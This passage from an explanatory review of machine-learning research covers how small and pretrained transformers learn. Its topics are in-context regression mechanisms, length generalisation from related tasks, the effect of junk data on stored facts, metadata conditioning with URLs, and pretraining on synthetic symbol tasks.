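Similar behaviour is weak evidence for a shared mechanism because different methods can produce it. In the example, least squares gives *W* = 2 immediately, while gradient descent approaches 2 until, after enough steps, the two methods' predictions are practically identical. Researchers have disagreed about the mechanism even in small transformers trained only on regression. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found that the smaller of these models behaved like gradient descent and the larger ones like least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the larger ones still use gradient descent but transform the data first.

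An intervention can distinguish methods that give the same answers, because it changes a value partway through the calculation. For example, replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-step circuit changed the model's answer as expected from the proposed mechanism. For regression, a researcher would first have to find activations in a pretrained model that seem to hold the current estimate of *W*. In the example, the estimate is 1 after the first step and 1.5 after the second. If the researcher changed the 1 to 1.2, the next estimate under gradient descent would be 1.6. A model using least squares would not be expected to produce 1.6.

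## What pretraining and noisy data change

Most of the small models described so far start from random parameters and learn from clean text about one subject. Pretrained models have already learned many other things from text full of errors and irrelevant material. Some experiments change only one of these conditions, much as Liu recommends making a toy experiment realistic one feature at a time.

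### Borrowing length from a related task

Small models often fail on problems longer than those in their training data. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers from scratch on short examples of one task together with longer examples of a related task. They found that the models could sometimes then solve longer problems in the first task too.

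One of the short tasks was addition with the digits in reverse order, so that the model writes the units first. Two longer tasks each covered part of the calculation. For 358 + 467, the outputs would be:

| Task | Output, units first |
|---|---|
| Add each pair of digits and ignore carries | 5170 |
| Mark where a carry arrives | 0110 |
| Add the numbers | 5280 |

Adding the first two rows digit by digit gives the third, which is 0825 backwards.

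Models trained only to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer numbers. When they were also trained on the two partial tasks with up to 32 digits, the models from the best runs could add numbers of about that length too. Training on longer subtraction problems also helped with addition. Cai and colleagues found the same effect in string editing and in mazes, where learning to find the shortest path helped a model do longer searches.

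Practice with long inputs isn't enough. In a control experiment, the longer task looked like addition but only required the model to copy the first number, and addition didn't improve beyond 16 digits. The tasks apparently have to share some of the calculation. Cai and colleagues also disabled attention heads one at a time and found that addition generalized better at the points in training when it relied on the same heads as subtraction.

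The effect is unstable, as results differed noticeably between five random starting points and accuracy on 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. The effect was also weaker without rotary positional encoding. Huang and colleagues, who trained models on LEGO alone, had suggested that leaving out positional encoding helps with longer problems. The best choice of positional encoding may therefore depend on whether a model learns one task or several.

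To test whether ordinary pretraining also helps, Cai and colleagues used SmolLM-360M, a small open model with published checkpoints from its pretraining on natural text and code. They fine-tuned on short problems, starting from checkpoints saved between 160,000 and 2.56 million pretraining steps. The later the checkpoint, the better it did on longer additions and larger mazes.

SmolLM scored close to zero on reversed addition before fine-tuning, but it may have learned ordinary addition, a closely related task, from its corpus. The mazes are better evidence of a general benefit, because the model had never seen the names of their squares. The experiment doesn't show which part of the corpus helped, and code may have mattered more than prose.

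So a model trained from scratch may fail on longer problems because it has learned no related task that could help. LEGO had already suggested this, as pretrained BERT followed chains much further than randomly initialized BERT. But pretraining doesn't guarantee success. LLaMA3-8B failed on DataAlchemy problems of unfamiliar length, possibly because its fine-tuning problems all had two operations, whereas Cai and colleagues varied the length of their training problems up to the maximum.

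### Junk text and stored facts

Web text contains much that isn't worth remembering, such as product serial numbers. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how such material affects what a model learns. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other facts, and estimated how many bits of this information a model had stored.

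With clean data, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training text "junk", biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored up to 20 times less useful information. A biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name. With 100 appearances per fact, a model with 100 million parameters would therefore store about 2 million biographies from clean data and, with the largest drop, about 100,000 useful ones from the mixture.

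More training recovered most of the lost storage. After 300 encounters with each fact, the models stored a third as much as they had after 100 encounters in clean data, and after 1,000 encounters they stored about three-quarters as much. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce storage, so the loss came from junk that kept introducing new facts.

Starting every useful biography with the same special token also helped. It cut the loss at 100 encounters from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 and eliminated it at 300. The models learned from the training data alone that the token marked text worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that developers could get the same benefit by putting a web address such as wikipedia.org before each document.

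Their junk was unusually hard to recognize because it had the same form as the useful text. Spam and product listings usually look different from an encyclopedia, so a pretrained model may have less need for a label. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) came closer to real conditions by mixing generated biographies with web text. They found that how much a model learns from the biographies can jump once their share of the data, or the size of the model, passes a threshold. A smooth law measured on clean data would not predict this jump. The reinforcement learning experiments showed a similar threshold, at 1%, for school problems.

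### Source labels on web text

Several groups have tested the suggestion about web addresses on natural corpora. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 across ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without the names. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match the higher score. The method helped at all four model sizes they tried, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three corpora.

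Random strings worked just as well as real domain names, as long as each site kept the same string. The model therefore needed only a marker of which documents belonged together, as in the small experiment, and not the meaning of a name like "wikipedia".

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, returned to artificial data to find out when labels help. They generated sequences of symbols from 32 related grammars and trained models from scratch, with up to five labels narrowing down the grammar. The test gave a model the beginning of a sequence without labels and checked whether it could finish it grammatically:

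| Length of the beginning | Trained without labels | Trained with three labels | Trained with five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 symbols | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 symbols | 82% | 88% | 83% |

Probes showed that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the grammar from a few symbols, which may explain why labels hurt on short prompts. With longer prompts, these models could identify the grammar almost as well as models trained without labels.

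Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found part of this pattern on web text. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. When the prompt contained five worked examples, a model trained with full URLs averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, against 46.7 for an ordinary model, and it matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Without examples, the model trained with URLs scored 46.9 and the ordinary model 46.7. Labels helped only with longer prompts, as expected from the grammar experiment, but they did not cause the expected harm with short ones.

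These gains are about one point, and at this scale chance can move a single benchmark by more than that. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and Fan and colleagues got no improvement when they tried the same recipe, possibly because they used different data and tests. Still, the gains in the original study were consistent across sizes and corpora, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

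The type of label matters too. Fan and colleagues found no speed-up from labels for a document's quality or broad topic. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise reports faster learning with fine-grained labels and no noticeable change with coarse ones. A quality score is the closest real equivalent of the token that marked useful biographies, so this part of the small-model result didn't carry over. However, the corpus was selected for quality and probably contained little junk, which made the test easier for ordinary training without labels. These studies also measured benchmark scores rather than the number of facts stored, so they don't test the factor of 20.

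### Different wordings and deliberate errors

Generated data can also be too uniform. Allen-Zhu and Li summarize an earlier experiment in which they trained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them to answer questions such as "What is Anya's birthday?" about half the people, then tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography with fixed wording, the models could reproduce the text but do little else with the facts, and they answered almost none of the test questions correctly. They could answer the questions when the biographies varied in wording and sentence order.

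Models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they read one version of a biography 1,000 times or a different version each time, so the extra wordings didn't use up storage capacity. The same was approximately true when another language model wrote 40 versions of each biography, although these contained some irrelevant details.

Well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings, since many people have written, for example, that Washington is the capital of the United States. Any problem that a lack of varied wording causes in a pretrained model should therefore be worst for facts that appear in only one or two documents. A researcher could test this by comparing facts that occur equally often in a corpus but in different numbers of wordings.

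Errors in the training text can also be useful. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on partly corrupted sentences from artificial grammars handled prompts with mistakes better. Web text is full of mistakes, so pretrained models resemble these models in this respect. If a model trained only on perfect sentences fails after a single error in the prompt, the failure may result more from its training text than from a limitation of transformers.

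### Symbols first, language afterwards

Some researchers reverse the usual order and train a model on generated symbols before training it on natural text. If this makes language easier to learn, the symbols and the language must have something in common.

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of natural pretraining such symbols can provide. They fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter transformer on six practical tasks, including summarizing articles and translating computer code, and compared different starting points using

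$$\text{share} = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}} - P_{\text{random}}}{P_{\text{natural}} - P_{\text{random}}},$$

where *P* is the score after fine-tuning. On SQuAD, for example, the model scored 17.2 from a random start, 77.5 after natural pretraining and 50.4 after the best synthetic task, which gives a share of 33.2/60.3, or 55%. These are the averages over all six tasks:

| Starting point | Share of the benefit |
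|---|---|
| Short training on Wikipedia (10,000 steps) | 77% |
| LIME, symbol puzzles based on three kinds of logical inference | 67% |
| Set, removing repeated symbols from a list | 65% |
| Copying a list | 46% |
| Random parameters with the same averages and spreads as a trained model's | 39% |

The last row shows that part of the benefit does not come from learning a procedure. Training moved the parameters into a range from which further learning is easier, and random parameters in the same range gave some of the same advantage. LIME's designers meant it to teach the basic steps of reasoning, yet the task of removing duplicates worked almost as well. A gain from a synthetic task is therefore weak evidence that the task captures what its designers intended. Natural text was also more efficient, since a short run on Wikipedia beat every synthetic task.

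Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, tested how much a model can reuse without relearning it. They trained models with 8 million parameters on three artificial languages made of matching brackets, then adapted them to simple English while keeping most of the parameters fixed. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the best of these models gave the right word a log probability that was on average 0.23 higher than the alternative's, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on English from scratch. The bracket models had therefore learned something they could use for English, but not enough to replace training on English.

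The strongest results come from using symbols as a brief preparation instead of a replacement. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained models on simple operations such as sorting a list or merging two lists without duplicates. They then trained all the parameters on natural text or code, and measured how much of that data the prepared model needed to match the prediction error of an unprepared one:

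| Data | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 55% | 66% |
| Code | 67% | 75% |

For the smaller models, the first stage used only about 2 million tokens, equal to 0.2 to 0.3% of the amount used in the second. The two stages had no tokens in common, so the researchers replaced the token embeddings with new random ones before the second stage. The benefit must therefore have come from the rest of the network.

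Jiang and colleagues also checked for simpler explanations, using two-layer models and simple tasks. In one task, which required recalling the value paired with a given symbol, models trained first on nested brackets reached 98% accuracy, compared with 11% without that training. Across the tasks, the benefit vanished when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each training sequence. It mostly vanished when they shuffled the trained parameters within each layer, which keeps the parameters' range but destroys their arrangement. A better range of starting values therefore explains little of the gain in these tests, unlike in those of 2022.

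The savings were smaller in the larger models, although the amounts of data also differed. Even the largest model was trained on only 6.6 billion tokens of web text. The model of the same size mentioned in the first section was trained on 4 trillion, about 600 times as many, and a head start may matter much less in such a long training run. Benchmark gains were also small. For example, accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose from 37.3% to 38.2%.

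### Shared structure without shared conclusions

These gains show that parts of a network can be useful for both symbols and language. In the earlier LEGO experiments, for example, attention heads trained on random tokens helped BERT follow chains of variables. Jiang and colleagues found that which parts are useful depends on the data used in the next stage of training. Keeping only the attention layers from the first stage worked best for code without documentation, while keeping only the feed-forward blocks worked best for natural language. For documented code, which mixes code with natural language, keeping both worked best.

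A conclusion about the symbol-trained model may not hold for the language model. Training on language changes all the parameters, so the model could lose a procedure for sorting lists and still benefit from the better starting point that symbol training gave it. To show that the procedure survives, researchers would have to find it in the model before language training, then intervene on the model afterwards to test whether it still uses the procedure.

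How well a model performs a synthetic task also does not reliably predict how much training on that task will help it learn language. When Jiang and colleagues trained models for different lengths of time on removing duplicates, the models that had learned the task only moderately well were the best starting points for training on web text. Training longer made them worse starting points, even though they got better at removing duplicates. For sorting, longer training kept helping.
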